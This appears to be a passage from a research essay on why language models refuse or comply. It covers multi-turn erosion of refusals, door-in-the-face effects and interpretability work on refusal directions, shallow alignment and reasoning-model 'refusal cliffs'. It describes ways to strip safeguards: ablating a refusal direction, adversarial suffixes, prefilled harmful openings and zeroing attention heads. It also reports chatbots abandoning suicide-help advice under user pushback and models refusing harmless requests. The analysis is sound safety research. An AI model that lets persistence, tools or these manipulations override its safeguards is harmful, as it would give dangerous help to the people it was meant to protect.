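In the first human experiment, by Robert Cialdini and colleagues in 1975, 50% of people agreed to a smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly. Later reviews found a much smaller effect, including one that estimated an odds ratio of 1.46. An effect of that size would raise Opus 5's rate of agreement from 29% to about 38%, but it rose to 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to under 2%. In people, starting with a larger request backfires mainly when that request is excessive or illegitimate.

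Opus 5 fully refused the large request in only 57.5% of those conversations. In many of the others, it had already supplied part of the ranking, and it then answered the small request at least 97% of the time. After a full refusal, it answered the small request 42.3% of the time. Restricting the comparison to full refusals still leaves a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting, so partial answers don't explain all of Opus 5's gain.

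The column for unrelated requests provides the most direct test of depletion. If refusing used up a general resource, turning down one request should make a model more likely to grant the next, whatever its topic. Two models clearly became more compliant, while five clearly became less so. The test is weak, since a single refusal would use little of such a resource. Jordan also never ran an unrelated harmless first turn, so we can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of changing the subject.

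These requests also differ from the bank email in that Opus 5 mostly declined them because it would have been guessing, not because it saw a harm. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model's compliance rose significantly. Opus 5's fell by 13 points, though that could be chance, since there were only 30 requests. Changing what was requested mattered far more. When Jordan had 265 of the refused requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of them.

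### Why a decline over turns is not depletion

Depletion requires a lasting change of state, but a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so only the text can carry an effect from one turn to the next. When a model writes its 51st reply, it processes the 101 messages that came before. A fresh copy given the same transcript would be equally likely to comply. People, by contrast, don't get as tired from reading about someone else's hard day as that person did from living it.

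For the same reason, a new conversation restores the first-turn rate. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found a trace of this in logs of people using older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, to write stories. Some users sent the same text again after a refusal. Among those who tried both ways, it got past the refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. So repetition by itself didn't wear the models down, and having the earlier refusal in view seems to have made another more likely. (Users chose when to start afresh, so the two sets of requests may differ.)

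Some products carry information from one conversation into the next, so a new conversation isn't always a clean start. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT can now write short safety notes about serious risks and use them in later chats. OpenAI also reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in its internal tests. A long conversation can therefore make a model more cautious if its developers train it to use the earlier context.

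A steady chance of giving in is enough to produce a decline. Suppose that after a safe reply the model gives in on the next turn with probability h, and after an unsafe reply it returns to a safe one with probability r. If sₙ is the share of safe replies at turn n, then

sₙ₊₁ = (1 − h)sₙ + r(1 − sₙ),

which levels off at r/(h + r). Starting from 96% safe, with h = 16% and r = 7%, the share falls to 48% after five more replies and 30% after fifty. The averages that Salmani and Lewis found are 49% and about 30%. Nothing in this calculation gets weaker over time, since h is the same on the last turn as on the first. Fitting two numbers with two free parameters proves little, and the real rates went on drifting down after the formula would have levelled off. But it shows that a fall from 96% to 30% doesn't require any loss of strength, only that concessions tend to last longer than refusals.

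### Context, consistency and deference

That doesn't explain why a model starts complying, or why it then continues. One possibility is that the amount of text dilutes the harmful request. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) reports that attention to the original prompt collapses earlier as neutral filler gets longer. "Fatigue" is a misleading name for this, since the model receives the filler as input and hasn't performed any task. The padding experiments showed that length alone can raise or lower refusal rates.

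The content of a conversation's history can matter a great deal even when its length hardly changes. In an experiment from *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety problems, researchers changed one earlier message in each of 60 conversations and kept the final request the same. In one conversation about a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, the edit changed the vehicle's stated height from 2.26 to 2.00 metres. When the edit removed the risk, the models went ahead in between 70% and 83% of the cases where they had intervened with the risk present. The four models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The interventions were practical warnings, not refusals of malicious requests, but the results show current models basing a late decision on an early fact.

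A more specific explanation is that the model stays consistent with its past answers. A model continues a text, and if the assistant has already helped in that text, more help is the most natural continuation. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues that scripted an earlier concession into the conversation. The share of objectionable requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse rose from 32.7% without the concession to 65.8% with it.

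An early refusal also seems to make later refusals more likely. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. Part of that gap must come from the requests, since a model is more likely to refuse blatantly harmful ones both at the start and later. Experiments that edit the conversation history are better evidence, and *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that inserting refusals made later compliance less likely.

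Jordan's results fit this account if we consider what each refusal covered. A model that declines to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, whereas one that declines to write harmful instructions would reverse its position by writing even a shorter version. This difference doesn't explain why the Claude models other than Haiku 4.5 became more compliant while Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less so, so training must also affect how a model treats its own earlier refusals.

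A record of past concessions doesn't always make a model concede more. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, put Gemma 3 12B in charge of a simulated silver-trading desk and presented a real trader's collusive messages as the model's own. With each added level of this history, the share of requests on which the model traded as another bank wanted rose by only 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

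The third explanation is that the model defers to the user when pushed. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, though they measured whether chatbots kept giving advice, not whether they kept refusing. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots and then rejected every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots suggested outside help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 kept suggesting it through an average of 0.01 rejections, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through an average of 9.94.

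Eight of the chatbots dropped the advice at the user's first "no" in at least half of their conversations, which is too early for exhaustion to explain it. After the user changed the subject, the advice reappeared in 53.6% of conversations. Chatbots had kept giving it through all ten refusals in only 27.4%, so in at least 26% a chatbot stopped and later resumed. Accommodating the user's stated wish would produce this pattern. Such accommodation may even be reasonable, since nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and several chatbots that stopped suggesting help kept asking whether the user was safe.

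A model can also abandon its position without pressure from the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, presented the options of medical exam questions one at a time instead of all together. On one set of questions, this lowered accuracy by an average of 16.4 points across 17 models. When every option was wrong and the models should have kept answering "none of the above", the drop was 32.4 points. Models that abandoned "none of the above" often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Declining to answer seems less stable than giving an answer, though declining to guess may not behave like declining to do harm.

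Consistency has the most direct support of the three explanations because it explains why both refusals and concessions persist. Deference better explains the first concession, particularly when it comes right after an objection. Salmani and Lewis didn't separate these causes. One could do so by replacing only the model's unsafe replies in their late conversations with refusals of the same length. This should restore most of the lost safety if consistency drives the decline, but make little difference if the user's persistence does.

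### A depletion test for models

The counterpart of an ego-depletion experiment would involve no persuasion. A model would first do a long series of demanding tasks unrelated to safety or, in control conversations, easy tasks of the same length. Each conversation would then end with a single request, either a harmful one or a harmless one with similar wording. Researchers can add each request to a separate copy of the same conversation, so that the answer to one can't influence the answer to the other.

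Hard problems usually produce longer answers, so matching the length takes care. A sorting task would avoid this problem. In the hard version, the model sorts a scrambled list by a complicated rule, and in the easy version it copies a list already in that order. The inputs then contain the same items, and the correct outputs are identical. Feedback should be neutral and the same for both groups, and no task should give the model anything to refuse or concede. For a reasoning model, the experimenters would also have to report whether earlier reasoning traces stay in the context, since the hard tasks would produce longer ones.

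A third group with no earlier tasks would show the effect of length. Varying the number of tasks, say from 5 to 80, would show whether any effect grows with more tasks. The experimenters should calculate d′ and c from the two kinds of request and check that the model can still describe what the user asked for. Detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85% with 80% power would take about 680 harmful requests per group, or fewer if all groups received the same ones. The requests within each group should all be different, because Jordan found that adding requests improved precision much more than repeating them did.

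If refusals fell more after the hard tasks, the model's behaviour would resemble ego depletion, but the cause would be different. A fresh copy given the transcript would refuse just as rarely, so the effect would have to come from the text, such as more errors or a stronger pattern of doing whatever the user asks.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though related studies cover parts of it. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) showed that switching tasks within a conversation could make the models of the time worse at the later task, but the tasks were harmless. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an essay on an experiment with 3,680 sessions, comes closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a document, and in half the sessions a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explanation. The models then filled in a survey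 of political attitudes. After the repeated rejections, they expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, with an effect of up to d = 0.6 in Sonnet.

The survey didn't measure refusal, and the repeated rejections both lengthened the conversation and treated the models unfairly, so the design can't isolate the effect of effort. A smaller follow-up, in which models wrote notes for future copies of themselves, is more informative about the cause. Copies that read notes from the grinding sessions shifted in the same direction, even though their own work was light.

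## Measurements inside models that answer without reasoning first

When a model refuses less often under load or in a long conversation, its replies alone don't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and helped anyway. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can distinguish the two. Researchers can record these numbers, or change them mid-computation to see the effect, in any model whose weights are public. That excludes most of the strongest commercial models, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller open ones. If such a model answers without a reasoning trace, the decision has to form between the end of the request and the first words of the reply, which narrows where researchers need to look.

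### One direction for refusal

At each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its own values to them. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find the difference-in-means direction, a researcher runs the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, averages each group's points at the same layer and token position, and takes the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

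Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Say the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.8, 0.6). For any activation x, the product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Removing the direction means computing

x′ = x − r(r·x).

If x = (6, 2), then r·x = 6, and removing the component along r leaves x′ = (1.2, −1.6). The activation (2, −1) has r·x = 1 and ends up at the same point. After the removal, the network can't distinguish inputs that differed only along r, but it keeps everything at right angles to r. The reverse operation adds the difference between the averages, which moves the harmless average (1, 0) to the harmful average (5, 3).

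Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 128 harmful with 128 harmless instructions at the markers that the chat format inserts between the request and the reply. Each combination of layer and marker gave a candidate direction, and for each model they kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed and best produced them when added. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it permanently barely changed the models' general abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge exam afterward, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

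"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports an exception to the claim in its title. With that direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Something other than the single direction was therefore preventing harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the content of the guidelines isn't the whole explanation.

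In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including harmful ones, ones beyond the model's abilities and ones too vague to answer. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in almost the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the refusal sounded. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that warranted refusal for other reasons. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. So a single direction works fairly well for switching refusal on and off, but it is too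 simple a description of how refusal works.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how a meaningless string built to break refusals affects the refusal direction. The string suppressed the signal along that direction, while a random string of the same length left it high, so length alone didn't cause the drop. The attention operations that contributed most to the signal had shifted from the request to the string. The evidence is limited to one string in one small model, but it shows that added text can weaken a refusal by drawing attention away from the request.

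When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga can be dangerous. The experimenters had caused this refusal, so the explanation looks made up to fit it. But the direction may represent danger, in which case the network did process yoga as dangerous and the explanation was accurate. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which is true, and that the name "refusal direction" describes only the direction's effect.

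### Registering harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal inside the model by comparing two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token before the reply, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so harmful requests it was about to answer sat among the harmless ones. Over-refusals showed the same split, so a model that wrongly refuses a question like the shop owner's about shoplifting may have represented the question as harmless and gone wrong only afterwards.

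To test whether the earlier signal concerns harm, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations for a harmless request along the harm direction, the answer changed to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the signal concerns harm, because a push towards refusing should have produced "No". When they pushed along the refusal direction, the answer usually stayed "No", and they concluded that the model's judgment of harm hadn't changed. I find this second result less persuasive on its face, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and the kind of word a push towards refusal would favour.

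 Zhao and colleagues themselves say, in a forum discussion of the paper, that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusal words.

The harm signal also stayed nearly the same after further training had taught models to accept harmful instructions, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. *HARC* (2026) again finds separable harm and refusal directions, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trains models to couple them.

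The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, so the term "harm signal" may suggest too much unity. It also warns that a direction can score well by picking up superficial features of the wording. If the harm signal does this, the recognition step could itself be a response to alarming words. A result from Zhao and colleagues counts against this. When they used Qwen2's harm signal as a detector, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to spot unsafe text.

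Tool use can greatly weaken the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools, switching off reasoning modes where they could. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Much of the drop appeared when the tools were merely visible and the instructions still told the model to answer in prose.

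The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94.1% in conversation to 9.6% with tools. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless requests well. A random harmful request scored higher on the harm direction than a random harmless one 94.7% of the time in conversation and 89.2% with tools (a measure called AUROC). If scores follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is d′ = √2·z(AUROC), which fell from about 2.3 to 1.7. If refusals had depended on this signal alone, with the threshold c unchanged, the refusal rate would have fallen only to about 90%. Nearly all of the drop must therefore come from the step between detecting harm and refusing.

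Rodríguez and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing requests with equal harm readings. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools. The comparison is imperfect because they measured compliance differently with and without tools, and the harm signal lay along partly different directions in the two settings. They also read the signal just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, and the harm and refusal directions overlapped heavily there. But the harm signal still separated harmful from harmless requests in a setting where Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever refused, so it can't have been mainly a refusal signal there.

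These results support the account that recognition is automatic and a separate step determines the response. They don't show that this second step is controlled in any useful sense. A tool that could carry out the harm is, if anything, a reason for more caution, but its presence made the models less cautious.

### What refusals in OLMo-3 depend on

If refusing is a separate step, it may use only part of what the network represents about a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training snapshots.

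Reblitz-Richardson first located the model's moral representation by comparing morally loaded with neutral text from three collections, which cover everyday actions, fables and short statements about conduct. The resulting directions formed early. After 1,000 training steps, their cosine with the final version was 0.869 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles), and by the end of the base model's training it was 0.999. Fine-tuning then rotated the whole representation by about 40 degrees but otherwise left it intact. The refusal direction's cosine with its nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees, so later training seems to have created most of it.

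The main experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. A typical pair would be a request for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help keeping honest records of it. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the run on one request into the run on the other, just before the reply, and measured how far this moved the network along the refusal direction and along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay within k moral directions, for increasing values of k. The table gives the share of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced.

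| Moral directions copied (k) | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions continued to change the model's judgment, but adding more than three had no further effect on refusal. With 16 directions, 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral representation. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal responds to a narrow signal of harm.

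The data show fairly well that most moral content makes no difference to refusal, but the other half of that conclusion has weaker support. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, two-thirds remains unexplained, and some of it could come from differences in topic or wording within the pairs. The sample is also small. The interval around the final 0.24 runs from 0.13 to 0.41, and the interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero, although the flattening appeared again in a second batch of 19 pairs.

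Removing the refusal direction then cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while its accuracy on moral judgments hardly changed (73% against 75%). The altered model could still tell right from wrong when asked, but this no longer affected what it helped with. This is the clearest evidence of narrow refusals, but it comes from a model that seldom refused even before the change. On requests graded by how bad the user's intentions were, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% at the worst level.

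Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nine out of ten such requests, gave a different result. The moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while harm alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions did not lower it. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to overlap considerably in this model. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson counts only the OLMo-3 experiment as a full causal test. The Llama comparison depends on the choice of one layer, so it is best treated as a reason for caution about generalising from OLMo-3.

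### The first few words

The refusal direction has its effect before the reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined what safety training changes after that point. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared a chat model's predictions with its base model's at every token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

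Dₖ = Σ pₖ(w) log[pₖ(w)/qₖ(w)],

where pₖ(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to w as the k-th token, qₖ(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose there are only two candidates. If the chat model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.15 (with natural logarithms). If the chat model gives 50% and 50% and the base model 45% and 55%, it is about 0.005.

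In the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the chat model's predictions for a harmful answer differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they forced a reply to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced part got longer.

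The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with a stock refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learnt from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training mainly had to make the model likely to start one. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

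Qi and colleagues point out that training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. The people who write training examples don't produce ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is never penalised for what it would write there.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation for why fine-tuning changes the opening of a refusal and leaves the rest almost unchanged. A model that predicts one token at a time tends to continue in whatever way the text has begun, which is called autoregressive consistency. Under the fine-tuning loss −Σ log p, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability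 of 5%, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 98%, because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.02.

Lyu and colleagues prove that shallow alignment follows if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, but real models are less certain than that. In the two Llama models they measured, token probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the push from training is still half its maximum. Their account therefore explains why training affects later words less, but not why it wouldn't affect them at all. The account also fits whole conversations, in which both refusals and concessions tend to persist.

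A model that is already writing a harmful answer can still carry an internal signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal gets clearer as the answer goes on, but that it shows up mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Perhaps the signal normally triggers a refusal only at the start of a reply. Training can change this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describe training that makes refusal less dependent on the opening of the reply or on a single direction in the model's activations.

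The most direct evidence of a cue triggering refusal comes from a base model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language. When they started the model's reply with an apology, it refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. When they instead started the reply with a word they had found while trying to improve the model's mathematics, it thought about the request first and refused more selectively. It then gave harmful replies to 0.2% of unsafe requests, but this rose to 42.4% when they changed the spacing and punctuation around the word.

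Wang and colleagues compare these cues to the bell that made Pavlov's dogs salivate. To show that training can create such a link, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model. Retraining raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 2.4% to 37.2% when a reply began with "Chicken". They didn't run this experiment on refusals, for which they found only that an apology makes the model's activations more similar to those for refusal text in the training data.

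In this experiment, the researchers inserted the apology into the model's reply. The result shows that an apology can trigger the rest of a refusal regardless of what the user asked. It doesn't show what triggers the apology in a chat model, and reasons for or against refusing would have to affect that step.

### Whether this makes refusal a habit

Parts of this evidence fit the habit account well. A stock opening sets off the rest of the refusal, and in OLMo-3 most of what the network represents about right and wrong has little influence on whether it refuses. This could explain why the models that Pattison and colleagues tested often recognised that a rule was unjust but still declined to help anyone get round it. Their recognition that the rule was unjust may not have influenced the step that produces the refusal. This connection is a guess, because those were different models and nearly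 all had reasoning switched on.

A behavior is a habit if it continues after its outcome has lost its value, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. None of these experiments varied the value of the outcome. Cutting the nerves to the rat's paw would stop the pressing whether or not it was a habit, so the result would not show that it was one. Similarly, a refusal direction could be the final step in a process that weighs context, permission and consequences, and removing it would still stop refusals. The finding that 11 directions derived in different ways all work as one control makes this more plausible, since many kinds of grounds for refusing seem to lead to the same final step.

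Shallow alignment is ambiguous in the same way. It changes the first few words of a response but leaves in place the base model's tendency to continue a harmful answer. This looks rather like effortful control, in which something overrides a default. But the KL measurements don't show that the override draws on a limited resource, and a model can produce a stock phrase without any extra computation.

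A devaluation test with internal measurements would be more informative. Researchers could give a model the request for the fraudulent bank email with and without a credible statement that the recipients have agreed to a security drill. They could then measure the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the reply. If refusal were a habit, both signals would stay high when the statement was included. If a separate decision took reasons into account, only the refusal signal would fall. If both fell, the permission would already have changed how the network represented the request. Repeating the measurements during a second task would show whether load weakens the harm signal or only makes refusal less likely when that signal is high.

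## Experiments on models that reason before they answer

A chat model that answers immediately has to choose between refusing and helping before its first words. A reasoning model writes a trace first, and on harmful requests the trace often reads like deliberation, with passages that mention a possible harm, cite a policy and discuss what the user might want. If these passages determine the outcome, refusal has at least the outward form of a controlled process, but they may only accompany an outcome the network has already settled.

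### Holding the trace fixed

A model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can lead to different reasoning traces, and the same trace can lead to different answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi used this randomness in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) to measure how much the answer depends on the trace. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks and had four open models write five traces for each request and five answers for each trace. They added 500 borderline requests for this test because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. An evaluator model that saw only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer to the harmful request).

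For each request, the team computed the standard deviation of all the scores together, then computed it separately for the answers that followed each trace and averaged the results. Suppose a request has two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. Half of all the scores are 0 and half are 1, so the overall standard deviation is 0.5. The scores within each trace are identical, so the average standard deviation within traces is 0. All the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. If the trace made no difference, each would lead to a similar mix of 0s and 1s, and the two figures would be close.

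| Model | Average score | Spread with only the request fixed | Spread with the trace fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halves the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminates it in GPT-OSS-20B, but these averages somewhat exaggerate the trace's influence. Suppose a model gives five answers after each of five traces, and one of the 25 answers complies for reasons unrelated to its trace. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. The standard deviation within a trace is 0.40 for the trace that preceded the compliant answer and 0 for the other four. The average within a trace is therefore 0.08, less than half the overall figure, even though the trace had no effect.

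Some individual requests provide better evidence. Their overall spread is close to 0.5 and their spread within traces is close to 0, as in the two-trace example. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five answers after a trace would match for one trace in 16, and for all five traces in about one request in a million. Every run on a request also starts with the same activations, because the network has processed the same text, so any difference in how the runs end must come from tokens that the model wrote along the way.

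So for some requests the trace decides the outcome. The test can't show whether this is also true for requests that always get the same response because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could make its decision during the trace and still reach the same one every time. GPT-OSS-20B's very low spread could therefore mean that it usually decides before reasoning, or that its reasoning usually leads to the same decision.

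### When the outcome settles

To find where in the trace the decision forms, the team took 32 requests with high spread from each of two models. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ten outcomes usually agreed early in the trace, often after a single sentence. For one request, the average score over 15 completions was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another with nearly the same meaning. With the same two openings, the averages were 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but was distilled from the same teacher. These results are close to what the habit account predicts, since a small difference in wording triggers one learned routine or the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually over the whole trace.

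Training may explain the contrast. DeepSeek fine-tuned its two small models to imitate about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and documents no separate safety training for them. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may pass on the form of deliberation without its function. The models also differ in size, so the comparison can't establish that training caused the contrast.

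Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical, including about GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations at the first token of the trace whether it would refuse. Across four open models, the probe scored a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time. The first token's text predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations, where it appeared abruptly at the end of the prompt.

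An outcome can be predictable before the network has decided it. A court clerk who has read the file can predict most verdicts before the judge starts to deliberate, because most cases are clear. Similarly, the probe may detect how harmful a request looks, which a later decision would usually follow. Even in the best case, the probe was wrong about one time in eight when refusals and compliant answers were weighted equally.

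Ri and colleagues then cut reasoning traces short and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured how divided the answers were with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Once the models had written 20% of a trace, it averaged less than 0.2, about the value for a 95-to-5 split.

They also looked for changes of mind in the reasoning traces. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in traces for 500 requests as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched sides. To test whether a switch affected the answer, the team cut the trace off just before and just after it, and sampled 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers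 already agreed. A model can therefore write "but on the other hand" without being any closer to changing its answer. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the time, so the models do sometimes deliberate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected requests for which different traces led to different outcomes, while Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets. GPT-OSS-20B could respond to most requests in the same way whatever it writes in its trace, and work out its answer gradually only in the few cases that could go either way. The trace would then appear to have more influence on the outcome in a set with more borderline requests and fewer blatant ones.

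The activations also suggest that the decision to refuse is less localised in reasoning models than in chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction at the end of the prompt and another across the reasoning trace, and the two had little in common. Removing either made the models answer many more harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on 487 requests fell from 93.4% to 7.0% after removing the first direction and to 3.5% after removing the second. But on 24 requests that all four models normally refused, the average score after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction, so many answers were still refusals or of little use.

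Removal also typically lowered the models' scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Llama-3 70B's exam score had barely changed in the equivalent experiment on chat models. The tests may explain part of the larger drop, since a small error that hardly matters in a multiple-choice exam can ruin a long calculation. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its traces on the 24 requests when the end-of-prompt direction was removed.

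### The refusal cliff

Some reasoning models seem ready to refuse for most of the trace and then help anyway. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples, a mix of harmful requests that a model had refused and ordinary requests that it had answered. The probe computes a refusal score σ(w·h + b) from the activations h, where w and b are learned in training. It classified new examples correctly more than 95% of the time. The team then computed the score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

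In models with weak safety training, including the small DeepSeek ones, the score for harmful requests rose and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, which only mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refused more reliably showed little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end.

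To find the cause, the team examined the attention heads, which operate in parallel within each layer. They ran the probe on each head's output separately to see whether it raised or lowered the refusal score at the cliff. A small minority of heads lowered it strongly. Setting the output of the 3% that lowered it most to zero brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Before this change, the two DeepSeek models had given harmful answers to about 32% of direct harmful requests.

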